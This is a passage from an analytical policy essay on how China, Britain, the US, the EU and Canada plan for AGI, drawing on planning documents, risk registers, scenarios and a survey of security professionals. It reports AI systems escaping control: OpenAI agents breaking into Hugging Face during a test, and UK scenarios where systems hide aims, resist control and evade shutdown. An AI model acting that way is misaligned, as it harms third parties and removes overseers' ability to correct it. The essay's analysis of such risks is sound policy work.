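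Study sessions sometimes precede action. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk points out that the industry ministry quoted a 2019 session on blockchain in its 2021 guidance. The next major document after the 2025 session was the State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government.

The plan's milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 measure adoption, though Johnson treats them as proof that AGI had become part of national planning. The State Council wanted uptake of new intelligent devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and it wanted a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. China could meet all three targets with models no better than today's, and building AGI would not guarantee that it met them.

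### Half a sentence in the five-year plan

The five-year plan adopted in March 2026 contains the most important use of the term so far. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, it tells officials to "explore development paths" for 通用人工智能 (探索通用人工智能发展路径). The online post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* drew attention to the phrase and complained that the drafters had given half a sentence in 140 pages to the most important invention in history.

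Readers disagreed about what it meant. One thought "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was the better translation and noted that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017. Another replied on the LessWrong copy of the post that earlier documents mattered less, because a five-year plan sets priorities that usually affect provincial leaders' promotions and so commits state resources.

The verb "explore" is a reason to read the term as AGI here, because Chinese companies already sold general-purpose models in 2026 and there would be little point in exploring paths to something they had. But "explore" also commits officials to very little. A province can do it with one research grant, and there is no target to miss.

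| Text | Use of 通用人工智能 | Likelier meaning | Dated targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | A subject of research | Unclear | AI leadership by 2030 |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Attach importance to its development | Large general-purpose models | None |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | In the title and throughout | Mostly large models, with some work on AGI | None for AGI |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | None | – | None |
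| "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Emphasis on agents and foundation models instead | – | Adoption by 2027, 2030 and 2035 |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | Explore development paths | AGI | None for AGI |

None of these texts gives a date or a probability for AGI, though the Chinese government may have a private forecast.

### Race, diffusion or company ambition?

The claim that Beijing is racing for AGI became prominent in Washington through the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project. Johnson's version is better argued. It requires only that the state build computing centres, fund research and set standards while companies turn breakthroughs into products, not that it run a secret crash programme. Johnson thinks it is a mistake to treat AGI and adoption as alternatives, because widely used AI brings in money and public support that help pay for frontier work.

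This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the two as alternatives, but almost any AI policy would fit the theory. Johnson counts the industry ministry's instruction on general and industry-specific models as a sign that AGI is now "written into the operating system" of industrial strategy, though "general" there can only sensibly mean general-purpose. A government racing to build AGI would also be expected to say who must do what by when, as the State Council did for adoption.

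Others think the state puts diffusion first, meaning the spread of AI through the wider economy. Their best evidence is the 2025 study session and "AI Plus". Luong, the US commission's own analyst, reached a similar view in March 2026. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding stresses wide adoption over being first, as Chessen and Martell did for the United States. But Ding argues that China is weak at adoption, citing regulatory obstacles, a shortage of skills and the country's limited uptake of earlier information technology. The government could therefore be stressing adoption as much to fix this weakness as because it thinks AGI is far away.

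If AGI is near and would do most of the work needed to get itself adopted, the case for prioritizing adoption is weaker. Chinese planners have not said publicly whether they expect this.

Chinese companies may also be pursuing AGI without it guiding state policy. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. The same writer has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, which fits most of them better than it fits Wu.

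Some of these people describe pressure from competitors. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a September 2026 blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. Liu expected AI to write kernels at least as well as Liu could within six to 12 months, but thought slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies' models would end Liu's career anyway. Liu called this a "cruel arms race" and wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, partly from distrust of Anthropic. This is one researcher's view, but it shows how a race can develop without a government ordering one.

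The third account fits the public evidence best, although the state is more involved than "not steering" suggests. It funds Zhu's institute, subsidises computing power and in 2026 put the search for AGI into a five-year plan. In July 2026, Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Such limits would make sense for a government that thought AGI was close, but they would make equal sense for one that had seen what Anthropic's Mythos could do to computer networks. A secret programme would not appear in any of these sources.

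### Control and the promise of a law

Xi spoke more directly about control at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, where he said people must ensure AI "always remains under human control". He compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (2026) added that without reins such a horse might run wild. Xi did not say when AGI might arrive.

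Two weeks later a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised to speed up an AI law (ITHome, 2026). The agency repeated the promise on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its high-technology department, said it would set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). Developers would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden, Wang offered transition periods and regulatory "sandboxes", where companies can test products under supervision.

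The Phoenix article presents this as China's response to alarms in Silicon Valley, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The incidents may have added urgency, but Xi had asked for new laws in April 2025, and the five-year plan already included sandboxes. China still has no single national law on AI, as the business magazine Caixin (2026) pointed out the next day. Life-cycle standards would be useful for AGI and for a faulty medical chatbot, so the promise is weak evidence of when the government expects AGI. At the same event, the agency promised detailed "AI Plus" plans for important industries, Securities Times (2026) reported.

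### The *Qiushi* essay

Qing Yuan (2026) gave a much starker warning in *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with what people expected and might even threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion usually means that AI systems rapidly build ever better AI systems. According to jacquesthibs, some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", but the threat to survival is explicit under either translation.

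Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Only two months earlier, China had dismissed American warnings as "fearmongering", as Catherine Thorbecke recounted in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). Thorbecke thought Beijing's more immediate fear was that people would use AI to tear society apart. The journal's essay also describes that fear, citing faked recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems as examples.

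The passage might be the journal's own view and not a change in policy. Qing Yuan quotes Xi elsewhere in the essay but does not attribute the warning about survival to him, and an article in a Party journal is not an order to ministries. But the editors evidently did not regard the warning as a slip, since *Qiushi*'s website (2026) republished the essay's section on dangers on 27 November under a new title, with the sentence about human survival intact. The Party probably now permits, and is willing to promote, open discussion of extinction from AI. That is a real change in what officials can say, but it is weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe.

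Qing Yuan does not use the term 通用人工智能, give a date or call for AI development to slow down. The essay asks governments to set firm safety limits while leaving companies room to experiment, and it gives as much attention to poor countries' lack of computing power and American export controls as to loss of control. Because rival states do not trust one another, it recommends that they start with less sensitive subjects, such as weather warnings, public health and disaster relief, before moving to harder ones. This is a reasonable way to build trust over many years, but it would be a poor plan if the author expected an intelligence explosion soon.

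## How far do governments now act as if AGI were near?

Budgets, legal duties and rehearsals are better evidence of what a government is preparing for than speeches and essays, because they require money or staff time. The table places each government on the scale of official commitment, from level 1 (dismissed as remote) to level 6 (treated as the central expectation). "None known" means there is no public record, though secret plans may exist.

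| Evidence | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No AGI budget line known | No AGI budget line known; £100 million to start what became the AI Security Institute | No AGI budget line known; €46 million to start the AI Office | State backing for an institute that researches AGI |
| Law or national plan | Defence act orders an analysis of AGI by 31 January 2027 | None known | AI Act and its code of practice cover loss of control | Five-year plan tells officials to explore paths to AGI |
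| Contingency plan | None known; a House amendment would require one | None known | None known | None known |
| Risk register | Annual threat assessment covers AI but gives no date for AGI | AI is a chronic risk, outside the likelihood bands | None known | None known |
| Exercises | Wargames proposed in the same amendment | Scenarios for 2030, with workshops for 12 departments | None known | None known |
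| Monitoring body | Pentagon steering committee, required by law; Center for AI Standards and Innovation | AI Security Institute | AI Office and a 60-member scientific panel | None known; Xi asked for risk monitoring in 2025 |
| Level | 5, in defence only | 4 | 4 for AGI, 5 for loss of control | 5 for research, 2 for preparation |

No government is at level 6. There is no public sign that any finance ministry has built AGI into a forecast of tax revenue or pension costs.

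The American entry depends on one provision, which created the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee. Much of the Pentagon's other AI policy is about adopting the technology quickly. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An official could agree with that because they think AGI is far off and today's systems are easy to correct, or because they think AGI is near and China might get it first, so the sentence doesn't show how soon the Pentagon expects AGI.

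China has two levels because a state can pay for research on AGI without preparing for the consequences. The EU also has two because its rules require companies to assess the risk of loss of control, but no EU body is known to have planned for AGI itself.

### Loss of control and Britain's risk register

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that officials kept all risks under review and that the 2025 edition already mentioned AI as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In reply to a second question, about how departments were coordinating their preparations for loss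 of control, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said many experts took the possibility seriously and pointed to the AI Security Institute's research, according to the same source.

The new edition of the UK's National Risk Register came out on 14 July with seven more risks. *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, in Infosecurity Magazine, lists among them cyber-attacks on digital infrastructure, water and police systems, a mass IT outage, and interference in democracy. Defence Online (2026) describes AI as making cyber-attacks more sophisticated and more common. Neither article mentions loss of control over AI among the additions. A week after the register came out, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

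Leaving AI to the Cabinet Office's *Chronic Risks Analysis* suits gradual problems such as job losses much better than an agent that copies itself onto rented servers overnight, because emergency planners, who have an agreed worst case for a pandemic, have none for such an agent.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the classified assessment would miss such a crisis anyway, since it excludes emerging risks more than two years away. They cite sources from 2018 and 2021 for the two-year limit, but the government's 2026 guide uses five years for non-malicious risks, so this objection may be out of date. Their other objection still applies. The register requires an estimate of likelihood, on which AI experts disagree enormously.

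### The 2026 scenarios

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, written with the AI Security Institute and the science department. As in 2023, the office did not assign probabilities to the scenarios and said they were not government policy.

| Scenario | AI's abilities by 2030 | Control and misuse | Jobs in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Automates many digital tasks but is weak at open-ended ones | Defences mostly keep pace with attackers | Losses mainly in junior roles |
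| Open Frontier | The same, with open models close behind the best | Frequent attacks; some systems escape control | Layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | Matches an average person at most cognitive tasks | Allies share safety standards | Unemployment stays stable |
| Transformation Economy | The same, with two US companies dominant | Systems are generally safe, but serious misuse persists | Unemployment as high as in a recession |
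| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The leading system hides its aims and resists control | Even higher unemployment, despite rapid growth |

The number of these futures that contain AGI varies with the office's definition of it. The office's glossary keeps the 2023 standard of "most cognitive tasks", which would include the last three scenarios. Its evidence annex uses a stricter definition that covers any cognitive task a person can do, and only Take-Off comes close to meeting it.

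As in 2023, the office advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI. The Open Frontier scenario supports this advice because rogue systems in it gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down, even though AI falls well short of AGI.

Even the slowest scenarios assume systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. By November 2026, the best models already had a time horizon of about a work week, meaning they could complete software tasks of that length about half the time. In the two middle scenarios, AI completes tasks that take a month or longer. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a month by the summer of 2027. Progress on software tasks alone would not make AI as good as an average person at most cognitive tasks, but a department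 that used Slow Burn as its cautious case could badly underestimate AI's abilities in programming and cyber-attacks.

Officials can use the scenarios in three ways. They can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. They can test a policy against all five futures to see where it fails. Or they can add a shock, such as safety checks that turn out to be ineffective, and see which plans still work.

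The Department of Health and Social Care assumed as a baseline that AI would be highly capable, and tested its strategies only against the three more advanced scenarios. Its officials reasoned that the important question was how Britain would use advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. This is close to level 6, but they applied the assumption to a stress test, not to hospital budgets. By leaving out the slower scenarios, they also missed the chance to identify plans that would waste money if progress stalled.

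### What US security professionals expect

Individual officials may expect AGI sooner than their institutions' plans suggest. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 US national security professionals for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, supported the survey. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or former government employees, with a median of ten years' service.

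The researchers defined AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents' median best guess for when it would arrive was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, although 20 people said AGI would never lead to it. The median AGI date is close to the Metaculus forecast of about 2033, but the respondents may well have read such forecasts.

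The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. If the chance were the same each year, that would be about 18% over five years, within the 5–25% band of Britain's register. But the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. The wording may explain some of the spread, since some respondents might count an agent that escapes a test for a weekend, while others might count only a permanent loss of control.

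Many respondents did not have the worst outcome in mind. Only 26% put the chance of AI killing more than 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or higher, and most put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate of 33% does not support that.

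Respondents were evenly split on whether reliable signs would precede AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. In written comments, respondents added that the government had no process for acting on a warning. If the sceptics are right, a government that waits for a clear sign of AGI before it acts will be too late.

Respondents most often complained that their institutions underestimated the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. The most cited gap in defences against AI threats was speed of response, which 59% chose.

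Many also thought the government depended too heavily on industry. It had too few technical experts and no independent way to test what companies told it, so companies could steer policy towards their own profits. Some said companies' models performed badly in national security work.

A vocal minority rejected AGI as a concept. One respondent said it was not a useful basis for policy, and another said the government could improve its AI capabilities without taking a view on whether AGI was likely. Several suspected companies of adjusting the definition to attract investors. These objections are a reason to plan around specific abilities, as the Government Office for Science also recommends, though they do not show that AGI is far away.

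### How far can the survey be trusted?

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a convenience sample. They sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. People who think AI is important were probably more likely to be invited and to accept. About 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 16% who named intelligence. Officials who work on other things, such as buying ships or running an embassy, might give a much later date for AGI, or none.

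The sample also mixes serving officials with people who have left government, all based in the United States. The researchers did not randomise the order of the answer options, which can favour those near the top. The survey closed six days before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so respondents might be more worried now.

About 34 of the 111 respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. The report's foreword attributes this result, one of the most prominent, to a majority of respondents, but the 34 are a majority (61%) only of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimate of the risk may be below their limit.

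The survey is good evidence that many US security professionals who work on AI take the possibility of AGI in the early 2030s seriously, but it is a poor guide to what the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies as a whole believe.

### What would a crisis plan contain?

In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* concluded that the US government had "yet to develop robust contingency plans" for advanced AI. The report drew on a meeting of about 80 people at the Capitol in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute funded both the meeting and the survey, so the report is not fully independent of the survey.

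Canadian officials have at least discussed which futures to plan for. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, held a workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives considered five possibilities for 2030: AI barely better than today's, advanced AI short of AGI, several controllable superintelligences, one controllable superintelligence, and one or more superintelligences that nobody can control. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, concluded that governments must prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years. It also called on governments to prevent anyone from building either until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable.

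Three of the five Canadian scenarios contain superintelligence, while one of Britain's five clearly does. The organisers chose the scenarios to expose neglected risks, so the proportion is not a forecast. The exercise puts Canada at level 3, and the conclusions are the two writers' own, not Canadian policy.

In August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues proposed a way to turn scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do. They point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet planners did not anticipate the symptomless transmission that made Covid-19 so hard to contain. Their method therefore starts from a varied set of crises instead of the likeliest one:

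1. Take four kinds of crisis: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attack and cyber-attack. Vary three yes-or-no features of each, such as whether AI has begun to improve itself, to get up to eight scenarios per kind.
2. List the government's possible capabilities, each as an action and a target, such as containing a deployed model.
3. For every scenario, judge whether a capability is relevant (A = 1 if so), whether officials could improvise it in time and whether anything could replace it. Score its effectiveness (E) and its harm to others (X) from 1 to 3.
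4. Choose a rule for setting priorities. A "no-regret" rule, for example, counts the scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2.

The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the researchers rated these themselves, with at most two ratings for each. All but one of the 13 needed advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of them at once, so a single gap could make the whole response fail.

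Getting institutions to work together ranked near the top under most rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis, it met the test in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing deployed systems. These figures could change with more raters, but they are a good reason not to treat a coordinating committee as a sufficient plan.

Defence planners have a further problem because their equipment takes decades to build. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe how planners have kept the pace of weapons development in step with that of the science available to adversaries. Builders started the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the US Navy plans to use the class until late this century. AI could make the science advance much faster. At the pace of progress between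 1994 and 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold did soon after.

The three researchers, all affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, also doubt that the threat of retaliation would deter an AI system outside human control. They recommend monitoring for such systems, studying them on a computer with no network connection, and preparing dedicated response teams with resources already in place. They want an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a computing facility where AI agents would try to find new weapons and weaknesses before adversaries do.

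The case for the response teams is stronger than the one for the factory. Generous and colleagues call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries are using AI, or soon will, to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week, but they give no evidence for that number. The factory would also bring money to laboratories like their own. Response teams would cost much less and would be useful even if the guess were wrong.

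### What is still missing

According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody in the British government has the job of working out what an AI crisis would require across departments. The Cabinet Office did lead a 2026 assessment of all 23 of the country's emergency-response capabilities, with help from the Government Office for Science. In the United States, several bodies each have part of the responsibility for planning for an AI crisis. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a single hub for intelligence, planning and policy, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

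Legislators have also done more to make companies report incidents than to decide what happens after a report. The EU and California have reporting rules, and New York's take effect in January 2027. These laws are useful only if the office that receives a report can find out what happened and contain the incident. None of the four governments has a known public threshold for starting an emergency response to AI, and the method that Mengesha and colleagues propose does not include one.

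Governments outside the United States, such as those of Britain and EU member states, might also need American help within hours, because officials can most easily cut off a rogue system's computing power if the data centre is in their own country. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that allies exchange scenarios now, which they could do without revealing secret intelligence, and check which contacts at AI companies and foreign regulators they could rely on. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyber-attack and the Covid-19 pandemic, officials built such networks only after the emergency had begun.

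## Did governments update too late, or overcorrect toward hype?

The missing crisis plans suggest that governments have moved too slowly. Several critics think the bigger mistake was letting AGI shape policy at all. Both charges are easy to make in hindsight, so they should be judged by a standard that an official could have applied at the time.

### A standard without hindsight

A fair standard compares what officials believed at a given time with the evidence published by then. An official who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 would not be proved wrong if it arrived in 2029. The standard should also use the whole range of expert forecasts, including the early dates, not just the median.

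Published forecasts provide a rough benchmark for judging governments' expectations. The 2016 survey gave a 10% chance of something like AGI by 2025, and Cotra's 2020 model gave about 8% by 2030. The 2023 survey gave 10% by 2027, and by late 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave roughly 25% by 2027. The definitions differ, but a well-informed government would have put the chance within ten years at around one in ten until 2022, and clearly higher after that.

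To show that a government was too late, a critic must also name a measure it skipped that was worth taking at that probability. Showing overcorrection requires evidence that officials went well beyond the forecasts, or that they spent money or restricted people on a scale the probability could not justify.

At least one person foresaw a good deal of AI's fast progress, though officials might say that nobody could have. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, published predictions for each year up to 2026. He predicted models that write "notes to self" before answering and groups of models that check one another's work, both now standard. He told an interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* that he was "just reasoning through the implications" of existing technology. Even Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer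 scientists who reject his view of the future, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

But people remember Kokotajlo because he turned out to be right. Officials in 2021 had no way to pick him out from other forecasters, and he has conceded that his predictions about AI's effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. A fair standard can require officials to have known that a forecast like his could be made from public research, but it should not require them to have believed him.

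### How long did governments take?

The table shows four turning points in the evidence alongside the first substantial official text and the first binding act that followed in each jurisdiction. A text counts if it deals with AGI or the most capable models, and an act counts if it requires companies or officials to do something. The order of events does not prove that one caused the next.

| | GPT-3 and scaling laws | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Reasoning models | Cyber capabilities |
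|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | January to May 2020 | November 2022 to March 2023 | September 2024 to January 2025 | April 2026 |
| Shift in expert forecasts | Almost none by the 2022 survey | Autumn 2023 | In both directions, 2025 to 2026 | November 2026, mainly on other evidence |
| US: text | *Global Trends 2040*, April 2021 | White House readout, May 2023 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
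| US: binding act | None | Biden's order, October 2023 | Defence act, December 2025 | Limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models, June 2026 |
| UK: text | National AI Strategy, September 2021 | White paper, March 2023 | *International AI Safety Report*, January 2025 | *AI Scenarios 2030*, June 2026 |
| UK: binding act | None | None | None | None |
| EU: text | Talks on general-purpose models, late 2021 | Parliament's vote, June 2023 | AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Expansion of the AI Office, July 2026 |
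| EU: binding act | None | AI Act, August 2024, with duties from August 2025 | None new | None new |
| China: text | None known | Politburo statement, April 2023 | "AI Plus" plan, August 2025 | Xi's Shanghai speech, July 2026 |
| China: binding act | None known | Rules on generative AI services, August 2023 | Five-year plan, March 2026 | None known |

The American government took about 11 months to publish anything relevant after GPT-3, and the British government took 16. The White House took about two months after GPT-4 and again after Mythos. OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024, and the Action Plan followed ten months later.

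Officials may have become more alert, or they may respond faster to things they can see. ChatGPT was a product ministers could try, and Mythos was a threat to their own networks. Scaling laws and reasoning models were advances in method, and governments responded to them more slowly. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but the slow response to reasoning models in 2025, after two years of attention to AI, counts against the first explanation.

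Binding acts took longer, and the faster ones were not necessarily more relevant. China had binding rules five months after GPT-4's release, but they mainly govern what chatbots may tell the public. Britain has passed no binding act on the most capable models, although it has built the best-staffed testing institute. The EU's duties are the broadest of the four, but they began to apply more than two years after GPT-4's release.

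### Too late

Critics who say governments moved too late can point out that most official texts before 2023 left out the small chance forecasts gave to AGI arriving early. Suppose British ministers had funded a £100 million testing unit with the National AI Strategy in 2021 instead of waiting until 2023. At an 8% chance of AGI by 2030, the unit would have broken even on average if its early work prevented £1.25 billion of losses when AGI arrived (£100 million ÷ 0.08). That is a modest sum for a national emergency, and the calculation excludes the value of anything the unit learned about ordinary models.

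Governments were late to hire people who could test and monitor models, but it is much less clear that they were late to write detailed rules. The European Commission acted early, in April 2021, and legislators then had to add duties for general-purpose models. A licensing law written around GPT-3 might have needed even more revision. Researchers' forecasts also hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, so an official who followed the average expert was no further behind than the field.

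By 2026 governments had fewer excuses. The Federation of American Scientists described American efforts as "fragmented" and focused largely on present systems, even though planning for more capable ones requires no confident forecast. The EU requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has "key limitations". It uses the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to show how similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law according to its purpose. It also cites a May incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

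Governments also have not agreed in advance on what would make them change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for abandoning the assumption that AGI is far off: AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or AI that does more than half of AI research. The best models' time horizon was already about one work week in November 2026. At the recent pace, it would double to two weeks in less than four months. If a ministry began discussing its triggers now, models might meet the first one before the discussions finished.

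### Overcorrected

The critics on the other side agree that AGI has distorted policy, but they disagree about how.

Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at Tech Policy Press, thinks policymakers have believed a sales pitch. His *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) relies on the AAAI survey's question about scaling up current methods, which did not ask for a date. The 2023 survey's median of 2047 supports the title better. He also argues that the definition of AGI shifts during Ben Buchanan's interview with Ezra Klein, from a system that can do nearly anything a person can do at a computer to one that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio says the second description would fit a calculator. If the meaning shifts within one interview between two well-informed people, a ministry will struggle to write a policy around the term.

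He also warns of "generality debt", the habit of postponing hard decisions in the hope that AGI will solve them. His example is that some enthusiasts want to use much more energy now because AGI might later show us how to fix the climate.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the concept of AGI. The subtitle of his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls it an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance". *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), from his research group, the Internet Governance Project, argues that the "myth of an omnipotent AGI" draws money and attention away from the risks of specific applications, and that the fear it creates leads to overregulation and central control of the digital economy. This is a good objection to anyone who treats intelligence as unlimited power, but it has less force against most government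 rules, which concern abilities well short of omnipotence, such as hacking or helping to make a weapon.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, fears the opposite result. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a goal so large seems to take priority over every other use of money and power. In its view, governments use the supposed inevitability of AGI as an excuse not to regulate AI already in use, and American administrations of both parties have helped companies race ahead. It points to the Reagan administration's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent a billion dollars on broad advances in AI, partly out of fear of Japan, and did not meet its own goals.

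AI Now blames hype for too little regulation, while Mueller's group blames it for too much. Each can cite a supporting example, since the White House deregulated in 2025 while talking of a race and the EU adopted extensive duties. But race rhetoric in Washington often came from people who thought AGI was not close, and the EU began work on its law before the current hype. Hype probably did more to strengthen policies that officials already favoured than to push all officials in one direction.

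*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a more theoretical version of the charge. It distinguishes ordinary hype, which lasts until a product disappoints, from "deep hype", which keeps attention and investment flowing with promises about transforming civilisation in a future too distant and vague for anyone to check. The paper argues that venture capitalists benefit from this uncertainty, and that the resulting story presents private companies as the proper guardians of humanity's future and regulation as obsolete.

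This describes undated promises very well, but it fits Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 less well, because anyone can check that forecast within months. Companies could still avoid being proved wrong by changing the definition, so governments that cite such forecasts should write down what would count as failure.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed argument against organising policy around AGI. They compare AI to electricity, and expect it to change the economy profoundly but slowly. A new ability has to become a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each of these steps can happen only so fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says the transformation will take place "over decades", and that on catastrophic risks "we have work to do but we're on track".

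In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene between an invention and its consequences. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the system. They therefore tell readers not to treat a disappointing model as evidence for the argument or an impressive one as evidence against it.

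*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that it does not follow that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies. Electricity also spread slowly, but it could not do the work of the engineers who installed it. If AI can help to build products, retrain staff and redesign organisations, it may shorten the delays that the "normal technology" argument depends on.

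### Which claims has 2026 tested?

Some of the sceptics' claims are about what AI can do, and events have begun to test them.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with about 20 in the spring of 2025.

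They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study makes the prediction look less safe, though it is not a direct test, because giving to charity is not necessarily against a donor's interests.

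Their newsletter also said in September 2025 that researchers were "nowhere close" to AI that improves itself. Fourteen months later, METR's central estimate was that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That weakens the newsletter's claim but doesn't refute it, because speeding up research with AI's help still falls well short of a system that improves itself without people. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that the framework was correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". This is a sensible limit, but governments also have to plan for a discontinuity.

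The break-in at Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory. If harm comes from deployment, a developer's tests should be relatively safe, yet OpenAI's agents attacked another company during one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving agents a route to the internet is already a form of deployment. That answer would be consistent with their theory, but it would also mean that governments must monitor work inside laboratories before a product exists. The break-in also counts against their statement that controlling AI does not "even seem particularly hard".

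Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument has held up better than their safety argument. Most British firms still did not use AI in 2026, and researchers have not shown that AI caused the slowdown in hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor say the two arguments are largely independent, so a reader could reasonably accept the economic one and reject the safety one on the evidence of 2026.

AI Now's claims about technical limits have held up less well. It cited an AAAI survey in which 84% of respondents considered the neural networks behind large models insufficient for AGI, and it called those models shallow. They may yet prove insufficient, but a model that can finish a week's programming or help to prove the Riemann hypothesis is not shallow in any sense that should reassure a government. These abilities also weaken the parallel with Reagan's programme, which produced few of the results it promised.

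### Claims that do not depend on the date

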